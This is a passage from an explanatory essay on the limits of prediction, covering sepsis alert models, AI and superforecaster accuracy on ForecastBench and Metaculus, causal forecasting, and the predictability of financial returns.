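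Wong and colleagues got better results for individual scores, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local retraining may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis starts early, so pooling all the hours can raise a model's AUC simply because it gives new arrivals higher scores.

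### Different hospitals, different definitions

Even after each health system had retrained the revised model on its own patients, the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. In the first hour, the model is unreliable without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, and 10 percent of Emory's. The published AUCs leave these patients out, but an alert system in use has to cover them.

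A model can have a lower AUC at one hospital even if it forecasts just as well for similar patients there, because the AUC also depends on the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

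Experts also disagree about who has sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

This disagreement limits how accurate a predictor can appear in any evaluation. Suppose every SEP-1 case is also a Sepsis-3 case. A perfect predictor of Sepsis-3 would then flag 5,832 patients, and 59 percent of its alerts would count as false under SEP-1. A perfect predictor of SEP-1, evaluated against Sepsis-3, would miss 59 percent of cases and have an AUC of only 0.70. All of these errors would come from the difference between the definitions, and there would be more of them if the two groups overlapped less.

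The Sepsis-3 label also depends on what doctors do, because it requires a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, the patient counts as free of sepsis and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The time of onset is disputed as well. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. They may have been quicker to recommend treatment than they would be on a busy ward if they knew the survey was about sepsis. Still, the revised model's median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, which would often be too late by the surveyed clinicians' standard.

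Some error would remain even if everyone agreed on the definition of sepsis. A patient may catch an infection on the fourth day in hospital, and no one could predict exactly when from the first day's record. At Emory, the revised model's AUC fell from 0.86 for sepsis within four hours to 0.76 for sepsis at any later time in the stay. This drop is consistent with irreducible error growing over longer periods, but the model may also be worse at using the early signs. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* (Rosenthal and Sabuncu, 2025) points out that medical researchers lack tools and experiments for measuring the limits of prediction. Those limits also depend on what information the model receives. Doctors' and nurses' notes may mention confusion or a suspected infection that the revised model's inputs leave out, and newer systems use language models to read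 these notes.

### Whether alerts save lives

A more accurate alert saves lives only if staff respond to it and their response helps. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured clinical outcomes in real use.

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from the SCREEN trial, which tested a simple rule on 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five hospitals. Its alerts used qSOFA, a checklist of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All wards began with the alerts hidden, and every two months the researchers switched them on in five more wards, in random order. Patients on wards with visible alerts were 15 percent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Staff on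 those wards were also about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes possible harms, including overuse of antibiotics and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

Randomised trials of more elaborate systems have mostly measured how quickly patients are treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a Thai trial in which a learned model had an AUC of 0.93. Its alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. In another trial, with 598 patients, an early-warning flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also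 spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

The larger claims for learned models come from non-randomised studies. TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours than when they did not address them. But clinicians may respond faster to patients with clear symptoms or on well-staffed wards, and those patients might have done better anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. Johns Hopkins says the system has reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

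HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) reports that sepsis deaths fell by 17 percent at two emergency departments in San Diego after the hospitals introduced a model called COMPOSER. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when COVID-19 was also changing hospital mortality. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of English hospital trusts, the odds of death fell at all three trusts after they introduced sepsis screening, but the fall was significant at only two once the researchers allowed for existing trends.

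*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports an even larger benefit for Epic's own model. The researchers trained models on records from before the alerts became visible, used them to estimate how many inpatients would have died without the alerts, and compared that estimate with the actual deaths. The expected death rate was 1.82 percent and the actual rate was 1.21 percent, a third lower. Only about a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to produce this drop alone. More likely, something else changed too. The alert period ran from late August to December, while the earlier period covered more than a year. If differences between the periods made the models overestimate the expected deaths, the error would look like lives saved.

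### When the forecast changes the outcome

If an alert prevents sepsis, it makes the model's forecast look too high. Suppose a group of patients has a 40 percent risk of sepsis without an alert, and the model correctly forecasts 40 percent. Staff get an alert for any forecast of at least 25 percent, and early treatment halves the risk. Only 20 percent of the patients then develop sepsis, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should be.

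The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, in which 20 percent of such patients develop sepsis. The model now gives them a forecast of 0.2, so the alerts stop. Without treatment, the rate of sepsis returns to 40 percent. The next retraining brings the forecast back to 0.4, and the alerts resume. No forecast for this group is right once staff act on it, because a forecast below 0.25 leads to a risk of 0.4 and a higher one leads to a risk of 0.2.

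Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes their central idea, performative stability, as a fixed point at which forecasts match the outcomes that result from acting on them. The example above has no such point, but one exists if staff respond gradually. Let p be the forecast, and suppose that closer attention to patients with higher scores lowers their risk to

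q(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 0.4 again halves the risk to 0.2. Repeated retraining then gives forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.275 and so on, converging to 0.267, where the forecast p equals the resulting risk q(p). The forecast is now perfectly calibrated, but 26.7 percent of these patients develop sepsis, compared with 20 percent when the hospital used the miscalibrated forecast of 0.4.

Accuracy after deployment is a poor measure of whether an alert helps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it influences and still have the largest possible error. A helpful alert can also increase the error. If it lowers a group's risk from 0.9 to 0.5, the irreducible part of the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the outcome is harder to predict.

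Alerts can also make forecasts look better than they are. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 label. Wong and colleagues recognise this risk but are partly reassured because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the revised model. But that share could also stay the same if alerts prevented some cases and added labels to others. They are also reassured that the hospitals were already using alerts from the original model, so the change in practice was small.

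One solution is to predict the risk a patient would face without an alert. The developers of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions instead of pursuing goals, face the same problem. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictor as an intervention, like giving a drug, whose effect researchers have to estimate. But if every patient with a high score triggers an alert, the hospital has no record of what happens to such patients without one. It could find out by hiding some alerts at random, as the SCREEN trial did, but this becomes harder to justify once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

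## Elections, conflicts and other world events

The circumstances of an election or a war never recur exactly, so forecasters of world events have few past cases to learn from, while a hospital can check a sepsis model against thousands of similar patients. Until recently, the best forecasts of world events came from talented human forecasters, but by the summer of 2026 AI systems had roughly caught up with them. Matching them doesn't show how much of the remaining error is avoidable, because they may have been far from the limit of how well such events can be predicted. Most of the tests also measure forecasts of what will happen over the next few months, whereas someone making a decision wants to know what would happen under each option.

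### Scoring events that happen once

Forecasting contests use questions with precise wording, a deadline and a named source for the answer. Organisers average each forecaster's Brier score over many unrelated questions.

That average depends heavily on the questions. A forecaster who always says 2 percent can expect a score of about 0.02 on events that each have a 2 percent chance, while even a perfect forecaster can expect no better than 0.25 on toss-ups. A score of 0.1 would be poor for the rare events and, over many questions, practically impossible for the toss-ups. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), an analysis of 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares language models with a forecaster who gives only the base rate, the share of such events that happen.

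A prediction market is a more demanding comparison because its prices pool the knowledge of everyone willing to bet. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of $0.60 implies a chance of about 60 percent.

### Superforecasters

AI systems are measured against human forecasters who emerged from a series of contests that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The Good Judgment Project, which relied on volunteers, won every year. Each year it put the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic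 Predictions*, they stayed accurate in later years instead of falling back towards the average, so their early success was not mainly luck. A company called Good Judgment now sells their forecasts.

The project also found ways to make forecasters more accurate. Each year, trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones. Volunteers randomly assigned to teams beat those who worked alone in all four years. More than half of the gains from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgements. Noise is avoidable error because it moves a forecast away from the best one available.

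### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from databases, for example whether the Philippines will have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The rest are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

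The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. If the price implied 70 percent, the forecaster said 60 percent and the event didn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

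Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model:

squared error of forecaster i on question q = aᵢ + g_q + noise.

Here aᵢ measures how inaccurate the forecaster generally is, and g_q measures how hard the question is. AI models that answered questions in several rounds connect the old questions to the new ones. The comparison with superforecasters is therefore an extrapolation through these models, and it becomes less reliable as more time passes since the 2024 round.

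### From a clear gap to rough parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a trend that suggested they would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

Part of GPT-4.5's success came from copying the market prices that ForecastBench showed it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price.

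The institute then invited outside teams to enter systems that used any tools they liked. By early 2026, the gap had narrowed to 0.017, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. One of the two leading entries came from the company Cassi AI. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. If the result differs sharply from the market price, a model reviews it. This review improved the score by nearly 0.01.

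The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's system was now the best AI entry, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The significance tests can't prove equality, since they would also miss a small real difference, and the institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

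Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a more direct comparison. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions at the same time as a team of the best AI bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures before 2026 are from Metaculus's own summary, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

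| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In the latest tournament, the Pros did better on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

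AI systems also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. People took the top two places in spring 2026. On September 5, an AI won the summer cup, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

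The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the July finding. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a human score from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the original research found that teams do better. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the forecasters had many questions and little time, and that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in a typical commercial project.

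This criticism is right about what the baseline measures. ForecastBench has not shown that AI matches superforecasters working in teams. The age of the baseline matters less for market questions, where the adjustment compares each forecaster with the market price at the time. It could even put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because if prices have become more accurate since 2024, for instance because AI systems now trade in these markets, beating the price by the same margin takes more skill.

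Metaculus's tournament also avoids the problem of an old baseline, and it found near parity between AI systems and Metaculus Pros. Good Judgment doesn't accept the Pros as a substitute for its own superforecasters. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for a contest in which superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Such a contest would settle more than another round of individual forecasts.

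The company also objects that many market questions are mainly about analysing existing data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records give forecasters a good start on these questions, so success on them is weaker evidence of judgement about unprecedented political events.

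Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also quotes surveyed superforecasters who object that ForecastBench tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The same selection effect made the best of the 160 entries in the Fragile Families Challenge look slightly too good. This effect is a reason to doubt any narrow lead by the top system, but it can't easily explain why 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions in July.

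### The market price as a benchmark

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price, each on at least 50 settled market questions. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because a few entries out of hundreds will seem to beat the market by chance.

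Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly passed without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, since the institute chose them as its benchmark before anyone knew their scores, but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had already done well on many of the same questions.

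Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters were shown, but the test used a newer one. ForecastBench displays the price from the day it compiles the questions and scores forecasts against the price ten days later, when they are due. An entry could therefore improve on the displayed price and still fail the test. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored better than they would have by copying the displayed price, though some of them may have been lucky or looked up a newer price. Converting Dominus's figures from ForecastBench's percentage scale gives these Brier scores for market questions:

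| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.060 |
| Market price on the due date | 0.077 |
| Market price shown to forecasters | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, with the price | 0.102 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 0.235 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.250 |

ForecastBench's own runs give models simple prompts and no news. Without the market price, the models did little better than always answering 50 percent. When they were given the price as a starting point, on average their changes to it made the forecast less accurate.

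A predictor can therefore score well on market questions largely by relying on market prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score on one decision by less than 0.01, so it would take many such decisions to demonstrate a real edge. The superforecasters on ForecastBench had also seen the market price, and some cited it in their reasoning.

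### What parity leaves unknown

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten quotes their reason, which is that much of the error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit. Parity between AI and people would fit this prediction, but it would also fit AI systems being on their way to surpassing people.

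Even if AI systems and people forecast equally well for a long time, that would be weak evidence that they had reached the limit of accuracy. They use the same news and market prices and much the same methods, so they may make the same avoidable mistakes, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge may have done.

A good score sets a ceiling on irreducible error, because no forecaster can beat the best possible forecast except by luck. Market prices are a strong benchmark, but two comparisons suggest they aren't the limit of accuracy. On market questions, Cassi's system had a score 0.022 lower than the price on the due date, with a 95 percent interval from 0.006 to 0.040. If that lead is real, at least 0.022 of the market's 0.077 was avoidable with the information then available. On the 57 of the superforecasters' own questions that have been settled, their Brier score was 0.083 and the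 market's was 0.100.

Some traders have also made money from pricing errors. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of the AI forecaster Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already made the easy profits. Successful traders are more likely than unsuccessful ones to tell their stories, so such cases don't show how inaccurate prices are in general. Markets have an advantage close to the event, because they absorb new information faster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that language models lagged behind markets in this way as the outcome approached, in a test on 1,367 events.

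Nobody has a comparable way to show that some of the error in forecasting world events is unavoidable. Weather researchers can rerun a simulated atmosphere, and demographers know roughly how often couples who try for a child succeed. Mellers and colleagues point out that history unfolds only once, so analysts can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says that there is a limit to how predictable social events are, but that nobody knows where it is.

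The limit on accuracy also changes as news arrives. Across 3,175 market questions, the market price's Brier score fell from 0.084 when the price was shown to forecasters to 0.077 ten days later. Some of the initially unavoidable error had probably become avoidable by then.

Known faults are better evidence that today's systems have room to improve. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that AI systems can't read some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. The systems are also still gaining on people. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the bots' deficit against Metaculus's Pros fell from 20 points to about 1. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten put general-purpose models only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. No test has yet shown AI clearly ahead of the best human teams,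 a result that could prove Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction wrong. Improvement on ForecastBench must eventually slow, because at 0.016 a year a forecaster starting from 0.081 would reach a perfect score of 0 in about five years.

### How far ahead forecasts remain useful

According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports an even larger gap between superforecasters and users of the company's public forecasting site. The users' average error 30 days before the outcome was larger than the superforecasters' at any point up to 300 days before it.

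In that comparison, skill therefore improved accuracy more than nine additional months of news did, and much of the ordinary users' error a month ahead must have been avoidable. The figures come from the company that sells superforecasts. They also don't show how far ahead world events can be predicted in general, because questions that stay open for 300 days may differ from those that close within a month.

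There is less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made several years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. AI systems have no such record, since the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months and ForecastBench, which includes questions up to ten years ahead, has settled mostly short ones. ForecastBench's early results on long questions could also mislead, because some questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, can close early only if the answer is yes.

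Metaculus's summary cites a test called Daily Oracle, in which language models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models recent news reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. This looks like shift error, because the world increasingly differed from the one described in the training data.

Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the pace of change increases. But the misses may not be independent. If one mistaken belief about the speed of progress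 caused them all, they are closer to one error than to many.

### What would happen if

A government considering a policy needs to compare what would happen with it and without it. A guardrail needs the same kind of forecast, because it has to estimate the harm an AI system would cause by taking a particular action. The contests described so far mostly test only forecasts of what will happen.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some condition turns out to be true, while a causal forecast gives the chance if somebody makes the condition true and changes nothing else. The two can differ widely. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the economy will be weak on election day. The opposition has an 80 percent chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 30 percent chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession after the election is 50 percent if the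 economy is weak and 10 percent if it is strong.

In this example, a recession follows 36 percent of opposition victories and 16 percent of opposition defeats. A forecaster who gives these two probabilities is exactly right and gets the best possible expected score. But the opposition is more likely to win when the economy is already weak, and its victory doesn't cause any recessions. A voter would be wrong to treat the difference of 20 percentage points as the effect of voting for the opposition.

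If the state of the economy, z, is the only thing that affects both the election and the chance of recession, conditional forecasts can be combined into a causal one:

chance of recession if the opposition takes office = Σ P(recession | opposition wins, z) × P(z).

This gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26, and the same calculation for an opposition defeat also gives 0.26. Real elections have many such factors. Ten factors with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

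When forecasters compare what would happen under two alternative conditions, only one condition comes true, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. If the opposition wins, nobody finds out whether a recession would have followed its defeat. Evaluators can pool many conditional forecasts and score those whose conditions came true, but forecasts about the options that decision makers reject stay untested. Actions that a guardrail blocks have the same problem, since nobody observes whether they would have caused harm. Hospitals can hide some sepsis alerts at random to learn what happens without them, but governments can't randomize the decision to go to war.

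Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new test.

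For causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay from that point as often as they like. They can then compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the change, and score causal forecasts directly. Freeciv is much simpler than world politics, but the researchers mainly want to know how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. That loss may be similar in the real world, although nobody can check it there.

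## Financial returns: how much predictability limited data can reveal

A share price already contains a forecast, like a prediction-market price. If traders expected a share to be worth 10 percent more tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise at once. Most later price movements come from news that traders did not expect, so models that predict returns, the gains and losses from holding an asset, explain very little of the variation. Finance researchers disagree about whether this is because almost nothing is left to predict or because much is predictable but can't be learned from existing records.

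### Weak signals and disappearing patterns

Models of returns rarely achieve an R² above 5 percent, as Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?* Finding such a weak signal takes many observations, and ninety years of monthly data on the US stock market provide only 1,080. The links between economic indicators and returns also drift over time. Laguerre shows that, in a family of models similar to neural networks, the damage from a signal that is weaker in use than in training grows with the number of inputs.

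Traders also remove the patterns they find. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that earlier studies had linked to higher returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26 percent less once the original studies' data ended, and 58 percent less after publication. Luck in the original data explains at most the first fall. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research. McLean, quoted in Fortune (2012), explains that these investors trade on the strategy, which moves prices closer to what the shares are worth and leaves less profit.

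Language models may be speeding this up. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 rate news headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They then simulated buying the shares with good news and selling those with bad news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. They call this suggestive evidence that investors had begun to use such models. But the largest fall came in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year, so something else must explain much of the decline.

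Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, estimate that a profitable pattern now loses half its strength in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. These figures come from a calibrated model, and nobody has measured the 18 months directly. Meng and Chen also cite Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that patterns cannot disappear completely, because then nobody would pay to look for them.

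Some predictability seems to remain. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had an AI agent search the web and rate about 1,000 large US companies every trading day from April 2025. Over nine months, the 20 top-rated shares gained about 50 percent, compared with 26 percent for the market index. The lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market, so the agent could not identify losers. Nine months is a short test, though the agent made its predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

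A predictor that traders act on thus changes what it predicts, as sepsis alerts do. Once trading has removed a pattern, the information behind it no longer helps predict returns, so the irreducible error has risen. A model trained on records from before the pattern disappeared also has shift error.

### The limits-to-learning gap

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that a model's low score is weak evidence that returns are unpredictable. They write the outcome as

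y = f + ε,

where f is the signal and ε is noise with variance σ². A predictor that knew f would have a mean squared error of σ², and its R² would be

R*² = 1 − σ²/E[y²],

where E[y²] is the average squared outcome. A score of 0 here means doing no better than always predicting zero. A model that has to learn f from past data scores lower, and the difference is the limits-to-learning gap.

Part of this gap comes from old noise. In many methods, including ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero, the forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. Each past outcome includes noise that has nothing to do with next month, and the forecast carries some of it along. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test months. The old noise then adds σ²L to the error. The model may also miss part of the signal, so its mean squared error is at least σ²(1 + L). Dividing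 by E[y²] and rearranging gives

R*² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L),

where R² is the model's own score.

The number of inputs matters because it affects how much weight the forecast gives each past month. A forecast that averages the past 100 months gives each a weight of 0.01, so L is 0.01. A model with many inputs relies more heavily on the few past months that resemble the present one, and their noise does not average out. In ordinary regression with p inputs and T months, L is roughly p/(T − p), the same extra error as in the example with the Fragile Families data. In ridge regression, L grows roughly in proportion to p/T. L depends on the inputs and the method, not on what the model is predicting.

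Suppose L is 0.25. If the outcomes were pure noise, the model would score about −0.25, and the formula would give a lower limit of 0. If the model scores 0, the signal it learned must have offset the noise it picked up, and the formula gives a lower limit of 0.2. Someone who looked only at the score of 0 would conclude that there was nothing to predict.

### Estimates for returns, yields and spreads

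Chen and colleagues applied this to 14 monthly US financial series, training on data from 1933 to 1989 and testing on data from 1990 to 2024. They made up to 20,000 inputs by passing random mixtures of the series through either a tanh or a ReLU function. The table gives some of their lower limits on R*², at a nominal 95 percent confidence, and the best score any of their models achieved.

| Series | Lower limit, tanh | Lower limit, ReLU | Best R² achieved |
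|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Long-term government bond yield | 27% | 15% | 1% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Spread between riskier and safer corporate bonds | 27% | 4% | 14% |
| Spread between long-term yields and bill rates | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Ratio of dividends to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A series can be predictable even if its lower limit is 0. The spread between long-term yields and bill rates has a lower limit of 0, yet one model achieved 8 percent.

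Chen and colleagues conclude that the apparent weakness of predictability in finance is often a "statistical illusion", and that market returns may follow a signal too complex to learn from the available data. By their formulas, a trader who knew a signal that explained 19 percent of the variance in returns could earn a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 by timing the market, compared with about 0.5 for a signal that explained 2 percent. The signal could last only if other traders were also unable to learn it, since they would want the same profits.

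As support, they report that series with higher tanh limits were also more predictable for their best type of model, with a correlation of 0.80. Without one series, the ratio of dividends to earnings, the correlation drops to about 0.3. That ratio involves no market price, so traders have no direct way to remove its patterns, and it is a poor guide to returns. The published limits are also the highest that Chen and colleagues found across many model sizes, and picking the highest can raise the chance of an overestimate above 5 percent.

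### If the noise changes

The proof assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed across months, and unrelated to the signal and the inputs. Raw returns don't have identically distributed noise, because its variance is higher when markets are turbulent than when they are calm.

A difference in noise variance between training and test can make pure noise look predictable. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise and L is 1. If the noise is equally strong throughout, the model scores −1 and the lower limit is 0. But if the variance in training was 60 percent of the variance in the test period, the training noise lowers the score less. The model scores −0.6, and the formula gives (−0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the noise looks predictable. If the test period is the quieter one, the limit comes out too low, which is a safer mistake.

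To guard against this, Chen and colleagues rescaled each series by its average and standard deviation over the previous 36 months and cut off extreme values. They then removed the part of each series that its own last value could predict. In simulations of pure noise with changing volatility, their confidence limits did not exceed the true value. But a 36-month average reacts slowly when a crisis begins, and the results are for the adjusted series, not the unadjusted returns that an investor earns.

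The proof assumes almost nothing about the signal. The signal may depend on the inputs through a rule that changes every few years, or on something the inputs do not include. Either way, a predictor with access to f would have information that the inputs lack, and no one with only those inputs could close the gap completely.

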